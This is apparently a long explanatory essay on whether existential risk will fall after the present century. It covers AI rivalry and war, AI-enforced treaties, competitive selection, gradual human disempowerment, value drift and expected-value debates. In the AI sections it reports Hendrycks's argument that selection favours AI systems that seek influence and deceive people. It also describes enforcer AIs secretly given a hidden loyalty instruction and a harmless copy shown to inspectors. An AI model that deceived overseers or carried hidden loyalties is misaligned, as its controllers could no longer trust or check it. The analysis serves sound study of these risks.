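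If triggering vacuum decay took more energy than a single star could supply, an enforcer could limit how much energy each civilisation controlled. This would fail if several civilisations secretly pooled their resources, and the enforcer would have enough power to cause the disaster itself. Civilisation could also send out machines to collect energy while people stayed near home, or let people live in virtual worlds where they could not affect anything outside. Ord suggested similar limits in his comment on the first essay. Such limits would remove some of the freedom that makes settlement attractive but leave most of the resources available.

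Stone considers moral convergence one of the best reasons to worry less. If advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, they may all refuse to risk destroying everything, even if they disagree about everything else. But agreement would not prevent accidents, and one dissenter among a million could be enough to destroy everything. Stone thinks the most likely motive for doing so is a moral one, the wish to stop suffering on an enormous scale.

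If settlers set out before anyone has designed a system of enforcement, others will have to catch up and persuade them to accept it. Stone thinks this would probably work for early missions, because later ships would be much faster. It would be harder once the settlers had built self-replicating probes of their own. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, as quoted in the first essay, give a median date of 2248 for the first interstellar mission carrying people, and a 25% chance that it leaves by 2116.

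Once the monitors arrive, they will have to work largely alone. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so a monitor there would wait over eight years for a reply from home, and one across the galaxy would wait tens of thousands of years. Each would have to judge new technologies for itself and still be enforcing the same law after millions of years.

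## Could many AI systems keep fighting or drift from their values?

The AI transition could leave many powerful AI systems, some owned by rival states and companies and others by nobody, rather than one order in charge of the world. Each system might at first do what its owners intended, but risk could still stay high if the systems went to war or their aims gradually changed.

### Why rational parties fight

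War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so clever enemies should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two AI-run powers, North and South, dispute resources worth 100 units. North has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. North can expect 60 − 10 = 50 units from war, and South 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful division that gives North between 50 and 70 units is better for both.

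In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that most theories of war don't explain why the two sides fail to make such a deal. The lack of a world government means that nobody prevents a war, but it doesn't explain why either side would want to fight one. He found two explanations convincing.

One obstacle to a peaceful deal is private information. Suppose North believes it has an 80% chance of winning, and South thinks North's chance is only 50%. After subtracting losses from fighting, North expects 70 units from war and South expects 40, so no division of 100 units can satisfy both. Honest talk may not help, because a weak side also gains by claiming to be strong. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the Russians underestimated Japan's forces. Japanese leaders could not convince them otherwise, because the Russians had no reason to believe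 claims of strength, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good deal but neither can trust the other to keep it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly can usually punish a cheat later, but not if the cheat has killed them. Suppose North would win 75% of the time if it attacked first and 45% if South did. North would need at least 65 units to keep the peace and South at least 45, which is more than there is to share. Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first often causes war by itself, since even in July 1914 Europe's leaders did not reason this way. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle by leaving fewer acceptable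 deals.

Commitment problems also arise when power is shifting. Suppose South has a 70% chance of winning today, but North is about to finish an AI system that will cut this to 10%. South can expect 60 units from fighting now. If it waits, North will have no reason to offer it anything, because by then South could expect nothing from a war. North would promise generous terms today, but nobody could make it keep that promise later. South therefore attacks now, even if it never expects North to attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

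Fearon also considers stakes that can't be divided, such as a throne, as an explanation for fighting, but finds it weaker because the two sides could take turns, draw lots or trade something else. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. If two princes draw lots for a throne, for example, the winner has to trust the loser to accept the result.

### What AI would change

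AI could make each of these problems easier or harder to solve.

| Cause of war | How AI could ease it | How AI could worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Rivals inspect copies of each other's systems | AI abilities are hard to measure, and revealing a planned cyberattack lets the rival repair the flaw |
| Advantage of striking first | AI monitors detect preparations sooner | An attack could succeed before any human could respond |
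| Shifting power | Rivals bind their future systems to today's deal | One breakthrough could change the balance within months |
| Indivisible stakes | Rivals build and control one system together | Control of the first superintelligence may look like a prize that nobody can share |

The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's ideas to the race to build advanced AI. It argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A state that expects its rival's AI to dominate it forever is in South's position. This danger mainly raises the present peak in risk. It would outlast the transition only if power continued to shift, for example because rival systems kept improving at different speeds.

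Fearon's puzzle assumes that both sides lose something by fighting. In the original example, the acceptable deals cover a range of 20 units because the two sides' losses from war add up to 20. AI systems with backup copies in many places might lose only one unit each. The range would then shrink to two units, and a small misjudgement could start a war. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, point out that a conflict can bring large losses for humans but not for the AI systems involved. Two systems that didn't need people could fight a war that killed everyone and consider their own losses small. Systems that cared about human lives would count those deaths as losses, so alignment would make peace easier to reach.

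AI systems may also be able to make binding commitments that humans can't. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of an AI that will cooperate if and only if the other side has committed to the same rule. But two systems with this ability could also commit to incompatible demands.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how AI systems could end up fighting even with no private information and perfectly credible promises. Two systems, Alice and Bob, can each commit to a way of bargaining before they negotiate. Bob may want to commit early to a high demand so that Alice gives way. Alice may refuse to learn Bob's commitment so that he gains nothing by making it, but Bob can do the same to her. If Alice ends up insisting on half the resource and Bob on 70%, they may fight. They could avoid this by adding a rule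 for renegotiating incompatible demands to their commitments, if they did so in time. The model shows that more credible promises don't guarantee peace, but it doesn't estimate how often they would fail to prevent a fight.

DiGiovanni's model covers only two systems at a time, and the number of pairs that could fight grows much faster than the number of powers. Ten powers form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance per century of starting a war that ended civilisation, the total risk per century would be about 0.4% with ten powers and 39% with a hundred. Alliances would change these figures, but a long peace among three powers would still be weak evidence that a hundred could stay at peace.

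### Treaties that AI systems enforce

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could solve commitment problems by jointly building AI systems to enforce a compromise. South could then accept 65 units in a permanent treaty, more than the 60 it expects from fighting now. North would keep 35, more than the 20 it could expect from an immediate war. Forethought adds that such a treaty could benefit both sides even if it did not last forever.

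The rivals would have to agree before any of them had an overwhelming lead, because a country that far ahead has little to gain from signing. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to speed up research dramatically.

Both sides would also have to know what goals the enforcers had. Engineers on one side might hide an instruction in the enforcers to obey that side's government in a crisis. Even if inspectors could read a system's goals, they would need to confirm that it was the one in use, because a cheating government could show them a harmless copy and run a different system. And the enforcers would have to be stronger than any force either side could secretly keep.

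The handover of weapons may be the most dangerous moment. If North disarms on Monday and South on Tuesday, South can attack on Monday night. They could transfer control in small steps so that neither gains much by cheating at any one step, but a slow handover leaves more time for power to shift. Even afterwards, the enforcers would have to apply the treaty to inventions its designers did not foresee, and one side might reject their interpretation.

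If such a treaty failed, the risk would return to its peak. Suppose the treaty had a 1% chance of breaking down each century, and each breakdown carried a 20% chance of extinction. The risk of extinction would then be about 0.2% per century, and humanity could expect to last about 50,000 years. That risk is far lower than 20% per century, but the treaty would have to be thousands of times more reliable to give humanity a 50% chance of lasting a billion years.

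### Competition as natural selection

AI systems that never fight can still compete, and competition may change their goals. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that anything can evolve, living or not, if individuals vary, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Developers build many different systems, copy the designs that work and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects this to favour systems that gain influence and deceive people when doing so helps them, even if no developer wants them to.

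A small advantage in growth would be enough for companies that let AI run everything to eventually overtake companies that keep humans in charge. Suppose the fully automated companies grow by 12% a year and the others by 10%. If the automated companies start with 1% of the combined resources, they will have half after about 255 years. If AI speeds up growth so much that the rates are 120% and 100%, they will have half after about 48 years.

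Finnveden and colleagues describe a world in which selection has much less effect. If developers can give an AI any goal without making it less capable, a system that wants to help people can compete as well as one that doesn't, by following the same business strategy and spending its wealth on people later. But a system that looks after people now has less to invest. The selection pressure against doing so would be slight if caring for everyone took only a tiny share of the system's resources, but severe if rivals were so evenly matched that none could spare even that.

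In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this could end badly without any single system being to blame. Companies automate one job after another, including management. Automated mines, factories and transport firms then trade mostly with each other. Each company does well by its own measure of success, but together they use up things people need to live, such as drinking water and breathable air. By the time people are sure of the danger, people depend on these companies too much to stop them.

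Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that leads to the same result whichever agents carry it out. If one company slows down, another takes its customers. Making each company's AI obey that company's managers would not change this, because the managers face the same competition. Laws binding every company could change it, but only if governments agreed on them and weren't competing in the same way.

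### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well largely because they needed people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the buyer earns money by doing work that is useful to others. Even cruel governments have needed workers and soldiers, and have tended to collapse when they couldn't meet people's basic needs.

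If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, these incentives disappear. A company that requires human approval for every decision loses to one that doesn't. Students stop preparing for jobs that AI may soon do, so employers find fewer qualified people and automate sooner. Companies spend some of their profits persuading governments and the public to allow more automation. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies then has less reason to listen to its citizens, and all of this can happen without anyone plotting against humanity.

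Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people might stay rich, through shares in companies or payments from the state, while losing their influence. If human incomes grew by 3% a year while the economy grew by 30%, then after fifty years people would be more than four times as rich but would receive less than a thousandth of 1% of all income. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford to live.

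Kulveit and colleagues regard even the comfortable version as an enormous loss of human potential. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on what the rest of the economy was used for. The future might still be very good if the economy supported billions of flourishing digital minds, but if it ran calculations that benefited nobody, humanity would have lost almost everything it could have achieved.

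They also state that aligning each AI with its developers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. This challenges the argument for a short peak, because the danger would continue after engineers had solved alignment. The claim that the loss would be irreversible is less well supported than the account of the incentives. Jedlička notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Governments with large oil revenues depend less on taxing their citizens' work, as governments would in an AI economy, and many of them are repressive. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people build while they still have influence may therefore survive after people lose their economic importance, although the comparison is limited because Norway still needs its citizens to run the country.

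### Drift from one generation to the next

Values could also drift in a world with no competition, because old AI systems will have to hand over their work to new ones. Suppose each handover carries an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of changing the original values irreversibly. The chance that they survive 10,000 handovers is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

With one handover a year, the risk of losing the original values is about 1% per century. With one a month, it is about 11% per century, and the values have an even chance of lasting 580 years. For the values to have an even chance of lasting a billion years with yearly handovers, the risk per handover would have to fall to about 7 in 10 billion.

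These figures hold only if the drift is irreversible. If the civilisation noticed and corrected nine out of ten changes, its values would have a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 handovers instead of 37%. Finnveden and colleagues propose checking each generation against stored originals to find and correct such changes.

However, a civilisation could preserve its goals perfectly and still be misled by a flaw that all its reasoners share. Suppose a civilisation wants to create as much happiness as possible, and one of its AI systems designs a new kind of digital mind that it thinks will feel twice as much happiness for the same energy. The system's argument is wrong, but every other system, including the stored originals, has the same weakness in its reasoning and misses the mistake. They all approve the design, and the civilisation replaces its happy minds with machines that feel nothing, even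 though every record of its goal is unchanged.

Extra copies of an AI system can't correct a mistake that every copy would make. If five systems each have an independent 10% chance of accepting a bad argument, a majority will accept it less than 1% of the time. But if the systems all make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 10% however many there are.

The civilisation could build systems with very different designs, have them examine the question separately, and wait a long time before taking any step it couldn't undo. This should catch many mistakes, but it can't rule out a shared flaw, because whoever checks the reasoning also has to reason and could have the same flaw. A strict ban on philosophy would be a more extreme precaution, but it could leave the civilisation less able to protect itself, because people often have to answer difficult philosophical questions to decide whether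 a new technology is safe. The objection is strongest for ambitious goals such as happiness. A system that only has to stop people building known weapons would need to settle far fewer philosophical questions.

### Is lasting order possible, and is drift a disaster?

The essayist Wolf Tivy, in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, argues that no singleton, or single world ruler, could keep its values or stay united. Tivy thinks acting on any value changes the world until the value no longer fits it. The example given is liberty in America, which seemed clear in the eighteenth century but has since become ambiguous, partly because of its own success. A singleton would also need specialised parts, such as armies and intelligence agencies, and each would develop its own interests. Tivy expects these parts to compete and sometimes go to war, since they would have no outside enemy to unite them.

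He also cites two decades of failed attempts to design an AI that provably keeps its values, and suggests that theorems such as Gödel's, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself, may make such a design impossible. This is the weakest part of his case, because an institution can last without a proof that it will never fail, as long as its chance of failure is very small. Engineers build very reliable aircraft without such proofs. His argument about factions is stronger, but it relies on human organisations, whose members want money and status for themselves. Copies of a single AI might want neither, although copies that spent years doing different jobs could still disagree.

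If Tivy is right, aligned superintelligence can't keep the peace forever, and war will return whenever the ruling system breaks apart. A misaligned superintelligence would also be unable to lock in a future that follows its own goals. Tivy does not find this reassuring for humans, since he expects AGI to cause human extinction if it works.

In *On Value Drift* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson describes drift as normal and observes that values have changed throughout history, with no obvious limit to how far they can go. Medieval Europeans would have found many modern values shocking, but few people today consider the change a catastrophe. If each generation may depart from its parents' values, the fact that AI systems depart from ours does not by itself show that something terrible has happened.

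This is a good reason not to count every change of values as an existential catastrophe. But past changes happened among humans, who all felt pain and nearly all cared about their families. Changes among AI systems might have no such limits. Even a normal drift would be a catastrophe if it destroyed most of what could make the future good. If one irreversible drift in ten did that, yearly handovers would carry an existential risk of about 0.1% per century instead of 1%.

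### What happens to the peak

The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% under different assumptions about later centuries. The unit is the value of one century like the present one. In the drift rows, every irreversible drift counts as a catastrophe.

| What follows this century | Later risk per century | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting safety | 0.01% | 200 |
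| Rivals stay on the edge of war for nine more centuries, then make a lasting peace | 20%, then 0.01% | 27 |
| A treaty keeps the peace but occasionally breaks down | 0.2% | 10 |
| Values may drift at yearly handovers | 1% | 2 |
| Values may drift at monthly handovers | 11% | 0.2 |

Continuing rivalry between AI systems makes the peak in extinction risk last longer, and a treaty that breaks down leads to another peak. If the systems' values drift steadily, there is no peak, because the risk is spread over so many centuries that none stands out. Gradual disempowerment of people would also prevent a peak, unless within a few decades they lose the power to reverse it.

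If Hanson is right that drift is usually harmless, most of the later risk in the last two rows disappears. But some of this century's risk may disappear too, because an AI takeover that left most people alive might then be just another change of values, and much less catastrophic than the argument for a pivotal century assumes.

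## What follows if we do not know whether risk will fall?

Dangerous technologies, wars between AI systems and drifting values all make lasting safety less likely, but none rules it out. For anyone who decides by expected value, this uncertainty helps the argument for a pivotal century. A small chance of lasting safety can add more expected value than a large chance of continued danger, because a safe future would be much longer.

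### Averaging over possible futures

Suppose the perilous period lasts only this century, the extinction risk is 20%, and people can cut it by a tenth, to 18%. Under the time-of-perils formula, that reduction is worth 2% of the value of this century and everything after it. The table shows the beliefs of someone who doesn't know what the later risk will be, where v is the value of a century like this one.

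| Post-peril risk per century | Probability | Value of the post-peril future | Value of the cut in this case | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 4v | 0.1v | 0.09v |
| 1% | 9% | 99v | 2v | 0.18v |
| One in a million | 1% | about 1,000,000v | 20,000v | 200v |

The expected value of the post-peril future is about 10,000v, so the cut in risk is worth about 200v. If risk were certain to stay at 20%, it would be worth 0.1v. More than 99% of the total comes from the case this person considers least likely.

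We should calculate the value of the cut under each of the three risks and then average the values, because humanity will face one of those risks rather than their average. Averaging the risks first gives a post-peril risk of about 18%, and a constant risk of 18% would make the cut worth only 0.11v. This understates the cut's value, because a future can't have negative length, so the short futures in the dangerous cases can't cancel the long one in the safe case.

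The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. *Extinction risk and longtermism* compares the economist Nicholas Stern's estimate of extinction risk, 0.1% per year, with Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. Humanity could expect to last 1,000 years at Stern's rate and 10,000 years at a tenth of that rate. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, the same as under a constant risk of about 0.018% per year, which is much closer to the lower rate.

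Shulman compares this to a result by the climate economist Martin Weitzman. If we don't know the right rate for discounting the future, the lowest plausible rate determines how much the very distant future counts, because higher rates reduce its value to almost nothing. Similarly, if we don't know the risk of extinction, the lowest plausible risk determines our chance of surviving into the very distant future. In the example, humanity's survival would be evidence that the risk was low.

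| Centuries survived after the peril | Chance of surviving that long | Probability that risk is one in a million | Average risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 18% |
| 10 | 19% | 5% | 11% |
| 100 | 4% | 23% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 1% | over 99.9% | 0.0005% |

After about a thousand centuries, the chance of survival almost stops falling. Being only 1% confident in lasting safety divides the value of the future by 100, whereas a constant risk of 20% per century would keep shrinking that value towards zero.

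Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that averaging an investment's future value, instead of its present value, makes the highest rate dominate. Economists who have since debated this puzzle broadly agree that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, but they still disagree about why and about when it holds. Their disagreement doesn't affect the survival calculation, because the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is the weighted average of the chances under each hypothesis.

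### How much confidence the argument needs

In his reply to *The discount rate is not zero*, Shulman puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state above one half, and says he believes Ord does too. He concludes that civilisation's life expectancy is "almost as long on a log scale as with 100%". If the chance is exactly one half, and risk otherwise stays at 20%, the cut in the example is worth about 10,000v, compared with 20,000v if safety is certain. Shulman thinks a critic would have to be well over 99% confident that humanity will never reach such a state, which he finds quite implausible.

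Shulman's probability is a personal judgement, but the argument still holds if the probability is much lower. Even a 1 in 200,000 chance that risk falls to one in a million would double the value of the cut, from 0.1v to 0.2v.

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) turns this into a general criticism of Thorstad, who had called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". Chappell replies that a probably false hypothesis can still determine the expected value. If someone is 99% confident in a model on which little is at stake, the remaining 1% may matter more. He adds, drawing on earlier work by Ord and colleagues, that when an argument concludes that some disaster has a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is mistaken may be much larger than that probability.

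In another essay, *x-risk agnosticism*, Chappell divides his confidence among several models of the future. He considers two ways a time of perils could end: settlements too far apart for one disaster to reach them all, or aligned AI that improves protection more than it improves weapons. He doesn't claim either is the most likely outcome. His best guess is that risk is low enough for humanity to survive without them, but he thinks it would be rash to rely entirely on that guess.

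A commenter on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* objected that nobody can avoid extreme confidence here. Anyone who gives a vast future a real chance must believe that if humanity survives to some distant century, say the fiftieth, extinction in that century is almost impossible. That belief can sound as overconfident as giving the time of perils hypothesis a tiny probability.

The example shows why it need not be. The person in the first table would estimate a risk of a little under 1% for the fiftieth century after the peril. Their estimate becomes tiny only after humanity has survived for many thousands of years, when a tiny estimate is reasonable.

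The commenter later withdrew the objection for a different reason. Even if risk in the Nth century falls only in proportion to 1/N, humanity's expected lifespan is infinite. This is correct, but the infinite total comes from times that humanity has almost no chance of reaching. If risk starts at one in five and then falls to one in six, one in seven, and so on, the first billion years contribute only about 58 centuries to the expected lifespan. Over that period, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.5v. A useful case for high stakes therefore needs risk to fall faster than 1/N.

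Shulman hesitates to claim the very largest values because our universe might be a simulation that could be shut down. A reader replied that this depends on how we model the danger. If we were certain of a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown every year, humanity could expect to last at most about a million years. But if there is an even chance that no such danger exists, about half the value of a much longer future remains. When we average over possibilities like these, it is hard for any single doubt to reduce the stakes by much unless we are nearly certain it is correct.

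### What the averaging leaves out

The figure of 200v depends on people being able to cut this century's risk equally well in either case. But lasting safety may be most likely if alignment turns out to be easy, and then the present risk would be lower too. If this century's risk is 2% instead of 20% in the safe case, cutting it by a tenth is worth 2,000v instead of 20,000v, and the average falls from about 200v to 20v.

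Another commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* gives an extreme version of this problem. An intervention could remove all extinction risk for the next ten years but only postpone the disaster by one second. With ten billion people alive, it would gain about 317 years of human life, however long a safe future might have lasted. The relevant question is therefore how much an action raises the chance that humanity both survives the peril and finds safety afterwards. Estimating the chance of each separately and multiplying them can give the wrong answer.

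The average also depends heavily on which possibilities we include. Suppose we add a 1 in 10,000 chance that risk falls to one in 10 billion per century, in which case humanity would last a trillion years on average. This raises the value of the cut from about 200v to about 20,000v. Adding an even less likely but longer future could raise it again. The calculation gives good reason to think the stakes could be very high, but 200v is not a stable estimate of them.

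### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad calls this way of arguing the "nontrivial probability gambit". In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, he complains that people who argue this way choose a probability such as 1% without giving new evidence for it.

Thorstad compares this argument to Pascal's Wager, which recommends belief in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any ordinary cost. The usual objection is that we can also imagine a god who punishes believers. But a claim that would have enormous consequences if true still needs evidence. Thorstad's own example is the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this a probability below 10^(−100), and he thinks the right response is to explain why it is implausible, without inventing a pleasant future to balance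 it.

Thorstad argues that the strong version of the time of perils hypothesis needs a lot of evidence because it combines four claims: that risk is startlingly high now, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and that it will then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. He doesn't think it is obvious that the four claims together deserve a probability near 1%, or even near 10^(−15). The probabilities of countless incompatible futures must add up to one, so most of them must be very low.

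His point about exceptions matters because even rare returns to high risk can greatly shorten humanity's expected future. Suppose that in the safe case, risk is one in a million in most centuries but returns to 20% in one century out of every thousand. Humanity would then last about 5,000 centuries on average instead of a million, and the value of the cut in the first table would fall from about 200v to 1.3v. A person can therefore think it fairly likely that risk will fall a long way and still reject the claim that this century's risk matters enormously.

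The argument from competing futures is weaker. It shows that most possibilities are improbable if we divide the future into very many. If we divide it into a few broad kinds, such as lasting safety, early extinction and repeated danger, at least one must be fairly likely. The time of carols is one very specific story, whereas lasting safety could come from a treaty, an end to invention, distant settlements or a protective AI. We can't decide how finely to divide the future by counting possibilities.

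Chappell accepts that people may give a hypothesis a vanishingly small probability if they sincerely think it deserves one. In a comment on Thorstad's post, he adds that neither side can treat its starting probabilities as the default and demand that the other do all the arguing. Thorstad is right that a figure of 1% needs support, but Shulman has offered some, as have Finnveden and colleagues. In his post, Thorstad doesn't answer their case for lasting institutions.

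### Taking away the zeros

Thorstad uses a strategy he calls "shedding zeroes". He starts from the claim that preventing extinction is many orders of magnitude better than other good causes, then raises a series of objections that each remove some of that advantage. In his earlier paper, *High risk, low reward*, he left out objections from ethics and decision theory so that the paper would persuade people who accept expected value, but he notes there that those objections would further reduce the importance of preventing extinction.

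Suppose the money needed for the cut could instead do good worth 0.01v with certainty. If risk were sure to fall to one in a million, the cut would be worth 20,000v, or two million times as much. If there is only a 1% chance of that, the cut is worth about 20,000 times as much as the alternative. Three further doubts, for example about whether the effort will succeed, whether the future will be good, and whether future people should count as much as people alive today, might each divide that advantage by ten, leaving the cut about 20 times better. Two more doubts of the same size would make the cut worse than the alternative.

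Defenders can't answer every objection by saying that the objection might be wrong, because each such reply reduces the value they can claim. Reflective Altruism considers this reduction large and doubts that anyone could make the reply a dozen times without giving up too much of that value.

But an objection usually divides the value by ten only if someone is about 90% confident in it. Someone evenly split between counting future people as much as present ones and giving them no weight would divide the value by only two. Ten independent doubts of this kind would divide it by about 1,000. Each doubt can also be counted only once, so someone who has already lowered the probability of lasting safety because AI might drift from its goals can't reduce the value again for drift.

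The reduction could matter morally even if preventing extinction remains the best option. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high and doing so violates no serious moral restriction. Thorstad points out that this argument works only if preventing extinction is much better than the alternatives. If it is only slightly better, a person's promises or duties to people nearby may reasonably come first.

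### Eighteen premises

The likelihood of the full story, in which aligned AI leads to a vast and valuable future, depends on the premises it needs. *Charting the precipice* (2023), by David Bernard of Rethink Priorities, lists 18 that it might need. Six concern the danger now, five the fall in risk, five the value of the future, and two the moral view used to judge it.

The premises about the fall in risk are that aligned AI can deal with all other existential risks and stop misaligned AI, that it stays aligned indefinitely, that bad actors never control it, and that no unforeseen danger defeats it. Several later premises are unrelated to survival. Two examples are that animals in the future do not suffer too much and that digital minds, if they matter morally, have lives worth living.

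If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, then 50% confidence in each would give the whole story a probability of 0.00038%, or about 1 in 260,000. With 75% confidence in each, the probability would be 0.56%. Reaching 1% would require an average confidence of about 77%.

Bernard offers these figures only as an illustration, and they would make poor estimates, partly because the premises are not independent. For example, an AI that could handle pandemics and nuclear war would also be more likely to stop a misaligned rival. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is favourable, and each premise has a 90% chance of being true in a favourable world and a 10% chance in an unfavourable one. Each premise still has a probability of 50%, but the chance that all 18 are true is about 7.5%, roughly 20,000 times what it would be if they were independent.

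Some of the connections work in the opposite direction. The danger now depends partly on alignment being hard, which also makes AI less likely to stay aligned forever. Bernard also suggests that to keep an AI aligned, developers may have to limit its abilities, which could leave it too weak to remove other risks.

The argument also doesn't need every premise. Digital minds are necessary only for the very largest estimates of the future's value. Contact with aliens might do no harm. Even if future lives counted for only 1% as much as present ones, a long enough future would still be immensely valuable, provided this discount didn't grow with time. Risk might also fall for reasons that don't involve AI.

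Splitting a claim into many steps can make almost anything look improbable, as Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI risk illustrated. The claim that risk stays high forever also depends on several premises. For instance, every attempt at a lasting treaty must fail, and dangerous inventions must either keep appearing or remain impossible to control. Listing the premises behind lasting safety therefore can't show that it is unlikely if the rival claims aren't broken down in the same way.

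Bernard concludes that it is reasonable to give this version of the time of perils a low probability, and that anyone who relies on it alone should be comfortable acting on chances below 1%. He doesn't defend a particular probability. The list is most useful for showing which questions people would have to answer to justify one.

### When is a chance too small to act on?

Maximising expected value can mean giving up a certain good for almost any chance, however tiny, of a sufficiently enormous one, which philosophers call fanaticism. Tarsney's model of space settlement favours work on survival, but he finds the case for that work robust on the condition that we "do not mind premising our choices on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs".

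The blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future in which the number of happy minds doubles with each fixed addition of energy, that chance outweighs futures with 10^52 people. By the same reasoning, people should care more about that remote possibility than about whether aligned AI ends the time of perils. Anyone who accepts this kind of argument at 1% but rejects it at one in a trillion needs a reason to set a cutoff between the two.

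Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* examines one remedy, which is to treat very low probabilities as zero and then maximise expected value over the rest. Thorstad lists three proposed cut-offs: about 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel, and about 1 in 2 quadrillion from the philosopher Bradley Monton.

These cut-offs apply to the chance that an action makes the difference between an early end and a long, safe future. The table assumes a 1% chance that safety follows if humanity survives. Its second row uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. The third row assumes that a smaller gift has a proportional effect.

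| Action | Chance of preventing catastrophe | Chance of also securing lasting safety | Cut-offs it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world reduces risk from 20% to 18% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 | All three |
| A funder spends $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | Monton's only |
| A donor gives $1,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10 trillion | Monton's only |

For humanity as a whole, a 1% chance of lasting safety is not small enough to raise the worry about tiny probabilities. The worldwide reduction in risk would fall below Condorcet's cut-off only if the chance of lasting safety were less than 1 in 2,000, and below Borel's only if it were less than 1 in 20,000. Shulman's estimate is far above both. Bernard's illustration is below both with 50% confidence in each premise and above both with 75%.

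Greaves and MacAskill defend acting on small chances by comparing it to wearing a helmet or a seat belt. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, yet nobody thinks these precautions fanatical. But we have good statistics about cycling accidents. Thorstad replies that the chance of success may be far smaller once we include doubts about the time of perils, the size of the present risk and the correct moral theory.

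Cut-offs can also stop donors from funding a campaign that they all think worthwhile. A million donors who each give $1,000 have the same combined effect as the funder who spends $1 billion. If the same campaign were a hundred times as effective, it would pass Condorcet's and Borel's cut-offs as a whole, but each gift would still be far below both, so donors who ignored chances that small would not give. Someone who wants to avoid fanaticism therefore has to decide whether to judge each person's choice or what everyone could do together.

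People can also act on the argument while limiting the resources they commit to it. In *x-risk agnosticism*, Chappell rejects devoting 99.9% of the world's resources to preventing existential catastrophe, but thinks 0.001% would be imprudently little. He compares the danger to an accident at a nuclear reactor, which is worth paying engineers to prevent even when its chance over a lifetime is below 1 in 1,000.

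## Does a peak in risk make this the most influential century?

People who call this century pivotal may mean that existential risk is higher now than it will ever be again, that making this century safer would do more for humanity's long-run survival than making any other century safer, or that people alive now can do more good with their money and effort than people at any other time. One of these claims can be true when the others are false.

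Suppose extinction risk is 20% this century and 19% in each of the next nineteen. This century is the most dangerous, but cutting its risk by a tenth would raise humanity's chance of surviving all twenty by only about 7% more than a one-tenth cut in any other century would. Or suppose that nearly all the risk falls in this century but comes from a black hole that nobody can see or deflect. Surviving this century then matters more than surviving any other, but nothing people do now will make it more likely.

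### What makes a time influential

MacAskill defines influentialness as how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at a given time. The unit has to mean the same thing throughout history, so his 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* uses a megajoule of usable energy, which might take the form of grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

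Under this definition, a person's influence depends on how much good they could do, whether or not they do it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if they never tried. Influence also varies among people alive at the same time. A farmer in the Central African Republic can probably do nothing about AI risk, even if this century is pivotal.

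MacAskill leaves investment out of the definition because he wants to know whether donors should spend their money now or save it for their successors. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If it grows one percentage point a year faster than the world economy, its share of that economy grows sevenfold over that period. Donors who care about the distant future therefore have a good reason to wait, unless the present offers opportunities that later times won't.

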